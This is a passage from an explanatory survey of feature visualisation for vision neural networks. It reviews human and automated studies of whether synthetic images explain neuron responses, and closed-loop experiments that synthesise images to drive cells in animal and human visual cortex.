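4. **Run a random-weight control.** Repeat the first three steps on an untrained copy, choosing its best neuron in the same way. If training is cheap enough, also train a copy on data without the pattern.
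5. **Draw synthetic stimuli.** Show the pattern alone on a plain background and vary one property at a time. Include near misses that would activate the neuron if the description were slightly wrong, such as angles for a curve detector.
6. **Intervene on the neuron.** Predict which classes should suffer, then set the neuron to its average output and compare the damage with that from removing random neurons in the same layer. If nothing changes, try removing similar neurons with it before concluding that the network doesn't use the pattern.

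## Do the images explain how a neuron handles natural photographs?

A synthetic image can activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does, as XDream's image did for CaffeNet's "goldfish" neuron. Using such an image to understand how the neuron handles photographs therefore means extrapolating from an activation that photographs don't produce. Researchers have tested this extrapolation by comparing how a network processes synthetic and real images, and by asking people to predict a neuron's responses to photographs after seeing its synthetic images.

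### Activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if an image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. They tested this in InceptionV1, using synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* for the class neurons in the last layer. Class neurons suit the test because their training determines what they should respond to.

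In each layer, they measured how similar the activations for two inputs were, using Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the activations rather than their sizes. They did this for two photographs of the same class ($S_{\text{same}}$), two photographs of different classes ($S_{\text{diff}}$), and a photograph paired with the synthetic image for its class ($S_{\text{syn}}$). The score for a layer is

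$$\frac{S_{\text{syn}} - S_{\text{diff}}}{S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the synthetic image resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does, and a score of 0 means it resembles the cat photograph no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images.

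The early layers are weak evidence for this conclusion. They detect edges and colours, so their responses to two cat photographs may be hardly more alike than their responses to a cat and an aeroplane. The score divides by the difference between those two correlations, which would then be very small. If the correlations were 0.42 within a class and 0.40 between classes, a drop of only 0.02 would take the score from 1 to 0. The low scores in the middle layers are a more serious problem for feature visualisation, because they include layers that researchers have described as detecting parts of objects. Running the same test on paintings and drawings of cats would help. If they also scored near 0, the result would partly reflect the unusual style of synthetic images.

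A high score wouldn't prove that an image is a good explanation either, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. VITAL, for example, matches the activations of real images in several layers, so it should score well almost by design. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead but its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

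### What a maximum says about other inputs

Two neurons can have the same preferred input and respond differently to everything else. Suppose each takes a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 as input, and they compute

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = \text{ReLU}(10x - 9).$$

Both neurons give their highest response, 1, at $x = 1$ and give 0 at $x = 0$. At $x = 0.8$, the first gives 0.8 and the second gives 0. If photographs only produce inputs up to 0.85, the first neuron responds to nearly all of them and the second to none, but a search for the preferred input returns $x = 1$ for both, so it can't distinguish them.

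Geirhos and colleagues generalise this result. Suppose we know which inputs produce a neuron's highest and lowest responses, and how large those responses are, and we want to predict its response to any other input. Guessing the value halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every rule and every neuron, there is another neuron with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. This holds even if we know that the function is a neural network trained to fit data, that it is piecewise linear, or that it is monotonic. They also prove that no rule can guarantee a correct answer about whether a response is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

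The result holds even for linear neurons with two or more inputs if each pixel has its own limits. Suppose pixel values range from −1 to 1, and two neurons have weights (6.9, −0.1) and (0.1, −6.9). Both have their highest response, 7, to (1, −1) and their lowest, −7, to (−1, 1). But the first responds to the uniformly bright image (1, 1) with 6.8 and the second with −6.8.

A fixed norm removes this problem for linear neurons. The preferred input then gives the direction of the weights, and the two extreme responses give their size and the bias:

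$$\|w\| = \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2\rho}, \qquad b = \frac{f_{\max} + f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Projected gradient ascent reveals everything about a linear neuron, but not about a quadratic one. For example, two quadratic neurons could respond to a three-pixel image $(a, b, c)$ of norm 1 with $\tfrac12(3a^2 + 2.9b^2 + c^2)$ and $\tfrac12(3a^2 + 1.1b^2 + c^2)$. Their highest and lowest responses are the same and occur at the same images, but they respond to $(0, 1, 0)$ with 1.45 and 0.55.

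Geirhos and colleagues find that knowing a limit on how quickly the response can change as the image changes helps only if the limit is very strict. Suppose a neuron's responses range from 0 to 1 over images of norm 1. The best and worst images are at most 2 apart, so the response must change by at least 0.5 per unit of distance somewhere between them. Even if it never changes faster than that, an image perpendicular to both is 1.41 away from each. Its response could be anything from 0.29 to 0.71, so we still couldn't tell whether that response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

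Trained networks, however, are far from arbitrary functions. The theorems show that every rule fails for some neuron, not that training tends to produce such neurons, and a rule with no guarantee can still be right most of the time. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, for instance, responded more strongly as a drawn corner became more like their preferred curve. For a neuron this regular, the preferred input is a good guide to how it responds to other inputs. But researchers had to test many other inputs to discover the regularity, because the preferred input alone doesn't reveal it. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using feature visualisation to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods.

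### Predicting which photograph activates a neuron

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well people can use example images to predict which new photographs activate a channel. The study tested channels of InceptionV1, averaging each channel's activation over all positions. A participant saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either synthetic images or real photographs. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

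In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without reference images, they were close to chance. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels that looked especially easy to interpret than for randomly chosen ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

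Synthetic images therefore help people predict responses to photographs, which supports the reply to the theorems. But accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs when people saw only one strongly activating image, and publications often show only one image per neuron.

One could object that the test favours photographs because the two images to choose from are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to describe how a network behaves on natural inputs. This is a good reply if we want to predict ordinary behaviour. The test is less informative about the other use of synthetic images, which is to find patterns that activate a neuron but appear in no photograph.

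### Covering part of a photograph

The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate what causes a response from what merely appears alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel strongly. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes, for example, should choose the copy where the eyes are visible.

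The study recruited 323 crowd workers, and each saw only one kind of reference image. The table compares the results with those of the earlier task.

| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the activating photograph, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Same task, second experiment | 72% | 91% | Not reported |
| Same task, one reference image | About 65% | 73% | Not reported |
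| Pick the better covered copy | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Mixing synthetic images with photographs, or blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch, made no real difference. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the workers' low accuracy.

People reached 60% without reference images because the photographs contain clues. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By this measure, synthetic images raised accuracy by about 32 percentage points in the first experiment but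 only 7 in the covering task.

Photographs helped just as much as synthetic images, which is evidence against synthetic images being especially good at showing what causes a neuron to activate. The covering task is a crude test of causes, though, because a square of fixed size may hide several things at once or only part of the relevant pattern. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, so some of the errors came from pairs with similar effects.

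### Larger and newer networks

Networks larger than InceptionV1 might be easier to interpret because they have more neurons to divide the work among. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, two of which had been trained on 400 million captioned images. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1 (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 channels and neurons.

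With photographs as reference images, accuracy was about 80% for every network, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved it. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer did worse than InceptionV1. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tested both. They didn't test synthetic images on transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them. They note that most settings for feature visualisation came from work on InceptionV1. They adjusted the most important settings for each network, but the method may still explain some of the other networks' disadvantage.

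At first, the two photographs were among those that activated the neuron most and least in all of ImageNet. The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using less extreme photographs, beginning at the 99th percentile of activation. Although such a photograph still activates the neuron more than 99% of photographs do, accuracy with real reference images dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic ones fell almost to chance.

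Synthetic images therefore helped people recognise the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly, but were almost no help with those just below the top 1%. One possible explanation is that neurons behave differently at lower activations, but the researchers found no separate groups in the distribution of activations to support this. A simpler explanation is that the relevant pattern is fainter in these photographs, or appears among many other things, so people can't spot it.

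### A score without human participants

Experiments with people are expensive, so in 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that its makers adjusted to match human judgements. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating photographs in a trial, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of reference images. The program calculates each photograph's average similarity $s$ to each set, and then

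$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-), \qquad p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $p$ is the estimated probability of a correct choice, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how steeply $p$ changes with the difference in brackets. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.4 and 0.5. The difference in brackets is then 0.4, and with $\alpha = 5$, $p$ is 0.88. The neuron's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

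The score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual neurons. Each neuron's human accuracy came from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect score would have had a correlation of at most about 0.82. In a stronger test, Zimmermann and colleagues used the score to choose untested neurons and predict which would be easy or hard. A new experiment with 236 people confirmed the predictions.

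They then scored more than 70 million neurons and channels in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Networks differed mainly in how many nearly uninterpretable neurons they had, not in how interpretable their best neurons were. This comparison used real photographs as references, so it doesn't measure how much synthetic images help.

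The researchers also scored a ResNet-50 throughout its training. Its score was above chance before training began, apparently because many of its neurons depended on colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A high score therefore shows that a neuron's responses are easy to predict from examples, but not that the neuron has learned anything useful.

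### A shortcut in the two-choice task

The two-choice task has a weakness that affects all these comparisons. A participant can pick the right photograph by noticing that the other one resembles the weakly activating references, without having any idea what the neuron responds to.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The study replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it prefers. With these references, people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The 2023 study had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer's gain is larger, at about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

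Small differences between networks in the earlier studies are therefore unreliable. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images is more secure, because Borowski and colleagues found it with all four ways of presenting the reference images, including two that removed the shortcut by leaving out weakly activating images.

Colin and colleagues asked people to click where they thought a feature would appear in a new photograph and, in a separate task, to describe the feature in words. Neither task offered a wrong answer that people could eliminate. The researchers used features from sparse autoencoders to avoid polysemantic neurons. For each feature, people saw a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and maps of where the feature was active in them.

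The clicking score compares the activation at the chosen point with activations in the rest of the photograph. A click at a point with average activation scores 50, and a click at the strongest point scores 100. For example, if the average activation is at the 70th percentile for the photograph, a click at the 85th percentile scores 75. The table gives the median score for each network, along with how confident people were in their descriptions.

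| Network | Training | Clicking score | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 | 3.68 |

The four general-purpose networks all scored lower than ViT-B, which is about the same size but was trained on labelled photographs. People were most confident about DINOv2, the network on which they clicked least accurately, so asking people how clear the images seem is a poor substitute for testing their predictions.

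Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions had higher scores. The scoring method doesn't seem to explain this, since it works slightly against such features. A random click doesn't average exactly 50, and it scores lower when activity is concentrated in a small region, because the average activation then lies at a higher percentile. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between their scores and performance on three visual tasks, but with only six networks they could have missed a moderate one. Their result is therefore compatible with the negative correlation across 835 networks.

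### Newer images and AI judges

The 2026 study used MACO, a much newer visualisation method than those in the earlier experiments. Its main comparison doesn't show whether MACO images help, because people saw them together with photographs and activity maps. Testing this would require comparing people who saw all three with people who saw only the photographs and activity maps.

There is better evidence that newer synthetic images are clearer than older ones. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL's images were easier to understand in user studies. In Zhou and colleagues' blinded ratings of DINOv3 features, the four people and two AI models rated EnergyDPS clearest. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.09, while a Gemini model gave them 3.09 and 2.57. However, given DINOv2's high confidence and low accuracy, we can't assume that clearer images lead to better predictions.

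AI models can also do the prediction task. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), GPT-5.4 looks at the 20 photographs that activate a neuron most, with maps of where it is active, and writes a short description. It then tries to pick out the five activating photographs among ten new ones. Results began to stabilise at about 20 reference photographs, more than twice the nine used in the experiments with people. The same procedure would work with synthetic reference images and would make it easy to compare all the newer methods. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead automates judging whether a neuron's example images share one clear theme or fall into several, and compares the results with user studies.

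The choice of test photographs matters as much as the choice of judge. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that many studies check a description only against the inputs that activate a neuron most. This measures recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the description. For a neuron that responds only to dogs, "animal" would get a perfect score, although the neuron ignores cats and horses. To catch this error, the test has to include animals that don't activate the neuron.

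Testing the full range of activations takes far more ratings, because most photographs contain nothing like the pattern. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduces the number of ratings about 30-fold by choosing the most informative photographs to show, and another fivefold by combining several people's ratings with Bayes' rule. Together, these methods cut the estimated cost of one study from $108,000 to $720, which makes human judges affordable for moderate numbers of neurons. Human judges are still necessary for testing whether people can understand a neuron from its images, because an AI model may detect a pattern in the reference images that people can't see.

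## What happens when the images are shown to living brains?

A search can raise a neuron's activation by exploiting quirks of the network, and tests on the same network may not reveal this. Neuroscientists can use a model of a brain cell to compute an image and then show it to the cell itself. If the cell fires more for that image than for suitable control images, quirks of the model can't explain the stronger response.

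### The closed loop

1. Show an animal thousands of photographs and record how each cell responds.
2. Train a network to predict the responses, and check its predictions on photographs it has not seen.
3. Run gradient ascent on the network's prediction for one cell, with a limit on contrast.
4. Show the resulting image to the same cell, often a day or more later.
5. Compare the response with the responses to control images of similar contrast.

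The recordings in step 1 are large. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of cells at once in awake mice. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, each shown twice, for cells in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing in primates. Even this is too little data to train a large network from scratch, so the researchers took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, learned a linear mapping from one of its layers to the cells' responses, and adjusted the rest of the network only slightly.

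The first experiments of this kind, called inception loops, studied the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice in 2019. The synthesised images made their target cells fire significantly more than the best images from linear models did. Many had complex shapes, which are common in natural scenes but differ from the Gabor patterns that textbooks associate with V1. The comparison with linear models is a demanding control, because a linear model's best image matches the cell's preference as closely as a single filter can. If the network's image does better, the network has captured something nonlinear about the cell, though this doesn't show that the image is the best possible one.

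In the same year, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo applied activation maximisation to area V4 of macaques. They built their model on a single layer of a trained network, and its images drove the cells (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025, *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*).

The fitted model is an extra source of error, because it has learned only from the images in step 1 and the search may produce images unlike them. One precaution is to test the model on a different kind of image first. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, researchers trained models on natural videos, then compared the models' responses to moving noise patterns and flashing dots with those of about 30,000 real cells in three mice. Another remedy is to repeat the loop. The makers of a V4 model described in Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI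 Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* alternated between recording and training, then compressed the model from 60 million parameters to about 12,000 with comparable accuracy.

### Letting the cell guide the search

In 2019, Carlos Ponce and colleagues evolved images directly from a cell's responses, without a fitted model, using a generator and a gradient-free search. Wang and Ponce have since used the same approach to compare two generators, DeePSim and BigGAN. Each search begins with 30 codes. The monkey sees each image for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 150-millisecond blank. The image's score is the cell's average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears. CMA-ES then uses the scores to generate new codes. A session lasts 10 to 60 rounds.

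Noise can affect this search, although model error cannot. Suppose a cell fires 40 times per second on average, which gives 6 spikes in the scoring window. If the count varies like a Poisson process, its standard deviation is about 2.4 spikes, or 40% of the average. A single high score is therefore weak evidence that an image drives the cell strongly. The average over a round of 30 images is accurate to about 7%, so Wang and Ponce judge success by comparing whole rounds.

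The search also works for only one recording site at a time, whereas a single set of photographs can provide training data for thousands of cells. Most of Wang and Ponce's sites picked up several cells together, so if a site responds to two unrelated patterns, a different cell may be responding to each.

### Textures and objects along the visual hierarchy

Wang and Ponce ran a DeePSim search and a BigGAN search at the same time for the same site, mixing their images in random order so that changes in the monkey's attention or the recording quality would affect both. They analysed 154 sessions from two macaques, in V1, V4 and posterior IT cortex (PIT). The table gives the share of searches that significantly raised the firing rate.

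| Area | DeePSim (textures) | BigGAN (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 (97%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| PIT | 67 of 106 (63%) | 65 of 106 (61%) |

This measure puts BigGAN at a disadvantage, because its first images already activated the cells more than DeePSim's did, leaving less room for a rise. The final firing rates are a fairer comparison, and they agree with the table. In V1 and V4, the final DeePSim images gave significantly stronger responses than BigGAN's. Among the sessions in which both searches succeeded, V4 sites reached 90% of their highest round average with DeePSim and 78% with BigGAN. PIT sites reached 82% with both.

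DeePSim did better than BigGAN in the earlier areas, but neither did better overall in PIT. Searches in PIT needed fewer rounds with BigGAN to reach 80% of the rise (17.7 against 22.3). In artificial networks, DeePSim did better in every layer.

Although texture and object images gave equal average responses in PIT, texture images gave stronger responses from 50 to 90 milliseconds after the image appeared, and object images gave stronger ones from 110 milliseconds onwards. In V4, texture images gave stronger responses until 110 milliseconds, after which the two were about equal. Wang and Ponce conclude that PIT cells become better aligned with objects late in their response. The two generators' images also differ in contrast and sharpness, which could affect the timing, but contrast alone would not easily explain why the order reversed in PIT and not in V4.

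Wang and Ponce argue that the cells respond to the local details that a site's two final images share, rather than to several unrelated things. To test this, they estimated which image features best predicted each site's firing. The estimates from the two searches had a median correlation of 0.13 within a site and almost zero between sites. The images were only slightly more similar within a site (0.414) than between sites (0.397), a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. This is evidence that some details are shared, but many of the cells could still be polysemantic.

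Wang and Ponce also checked whether a search had reached a peak. After a BigGAN search, they changed the final image step by step along up to 20 directions and recorded the response. At a peak, the response should fall on both sides, while on a slope it should keep rising in one direction. The results below cover only directions that significantly affected firing.

| BigGAN search | Peak within the tested range | Steady rise or fall |
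|---|---|---|
| Reached a high firing rate | 52% | 12% |
| Did not | 25% | 36% |

Some earlier studies reported that face cells respond more and more strongly along a direction, with no peak. These results suggest that the studies may have found no peak only because the experiments stopped short of the cell's preferred image.

### Models that predict equally well but control firing differently

A preferred input tests a model only at the high end of a neuron's firing rate. A stricter test uses a series of images designed to produce specified firing rates, from low to high. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to cells in regions of macaque IT cortex that respond to faces.

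The experiment compared a model that used a standard ResNet-50 with one that used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had learned to classify images correctly even after small changes designed to mislead it. Both models learned from responses to 800 photographs and predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

The researchers then chose ten photographs and altered each one by following a model's gradient, a method called feature accentuation. This produced 11 versions of each photograph, with predicted firing rates below, near and above the original's. The next day, they showed the versions to the monkey and measured the correlation between predicted and actual firing for the five most reliable recording sites.

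| Model | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The standard model's images mostly changed local texture such as hair and fur, while the adversarially trained model's images emphasised the contours of faces. No separate image generator was involved, so these differences come from the models and how the researchers fitted them.

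A high correlation shows that firing rises when the model predicts a rise, but not that it rises by the right amount. If a model predicts 10, 20 and 30 spikes per second and the cell produces 10, 11 and 12, the correlation is still 1.

The researchers also made images for which the two models gave opposite predictions. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that the cells' firing rose when the adversarially trained model predicted high firing and the standard model predicted low firing, and fell in the opposite case. This is strong evidence about the features on which the models differ, because a preference that both models share would not affect the result.

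Two versions of one architecture are too few to show whether the pattern is general. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger experiment that recorded from areas V3, V4 and anterior IT in five macaques. It used about 1,000 photographs and ten trained networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, some adversarially trained. For each network, the researchers chose the layer that best predicted each recording channel's responses. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs with similar accuracy, but only the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently produced images that changed firing as intended, with correlations above 0.8 for some channels.

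The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), published in October by largely the same Harvard team, draws the same contrast between prediction and control. Hundreds of models predict visual responses about equally well, but the leading ones differed when the researchers used them to synthesise images meant to control firing precisely. Each series of images again aimed at 11 firing rates, some far beyond any the cell produces for natural images.

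### Why a good predictor can control a cell badly

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a linear model. Photographs vary a lot in coarse structure but little in fine detail, so a model can be badly wrong about fine detail and still predict responses to photographs well.

For example, suppose an image has a coarse component $a$, with a variance of 1 across photographs, and an independent fine component $b$, with a variance of 0.01. The cell responds with $a$ and ignores $b$, but the fitted model is $a + 3b$. Over photographs, the correlation between prediction and response is

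$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.01}} = 0.96.$$

At norm 1, the model's preferred input is (0.32, 0.95), which is mostly fine detail. The model predicts a response of 3.16 to this input, but the cell's response is only 0.32. The cell's own preferred input, (1, 0), would have produced a response of 1.

Large errors of this kind are likely because the input to $b$ varies so little across photographs. In ordinary linear regression, a weight's standard error is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its input, so the error is ten times larger for $b$ than for $a$. Noise in the recordings increases both errors, and four times as many photographs would halve them. The experiments used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. This shrinks the errors, but too strong a penalty also removes real sensitivity to fine detail.

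The theory fits two observations from the monkey experiments. Models that failed to control the cells tended to add fine patterns that had little effect on them. Some of these models could still predict which images from other models would work. In the example, the faulty model exactly predicts the response to every image with no fine component, so it can predict how well a better model's images will work even though its own are poor.

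The theory explains less clearly why adversarial training helps. One likely reason is that it makes a network's features less sensitive to small changes, which leaves the regression fewer misleading features to use. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) found that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image easily disrupt the predictions of brain models based on standard networks, while random noise has little effect. Models based on adversarially trained networks were considerably more stable, with similar accuracy on ordinary images.

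Adversarial training does not make a network categorise images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 images on which two adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. The four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, but their average had to be close to 50% because exactly one of the two classifiers must agree with each answer. A better test is the 17 other adversarially trained classifiers, which agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

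### Human brain scans

Shinkle and Lescroart applied the closed loop to people, using functional MRI. This measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many cells, so the images show what large populations of cells respond to. They fitted a model to brain responses to film clips, using features from many layers of Inception V3. To make images for five brain regions, they searched in Fourier coordinates with random transformations.

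In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one participant and only in the fusiform face area for the other. Images based on four people's scans also worked in four different people, with significant differences in three regions. Because the controls were images made for other regions, the experiment tests selectivity but doesn't show whether the synthetic images activate a region more than photographs do.

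### What carries over to artificial networks

The distinction between prediction and control applies to artificial neurons too. A description of a neuron can predict its responses to photographs very well and still be wrong about patterns that are rare in photographs. This is easier to test in an artificial neuron, because it gives the same response every time and gradient ascent can search it directly. A researcher could train a second network to imitate the neuron's responses to photographs, compute a preferred input on the imitation, and show it to the original neuron. Any shortfall in the original's response would measure the imitation's error without recording noise.

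Fine noise in an image means something different for a model of a brain cell than for an artificial neuron studied in its own right. If the model responds strongly to noise and the cell does not, the model is wrong about the cell. When gradient ascent on an artificial neuron produces noise that strongly activates it, that response is a fact about the neuron, even if it does little to help a person understand the neuron's role. Replacing a standard network with an adversarially trained one may give clearer images and better control of brain cells, but those images show what neurons in the new network respond to rather than what the original neurons respond to.
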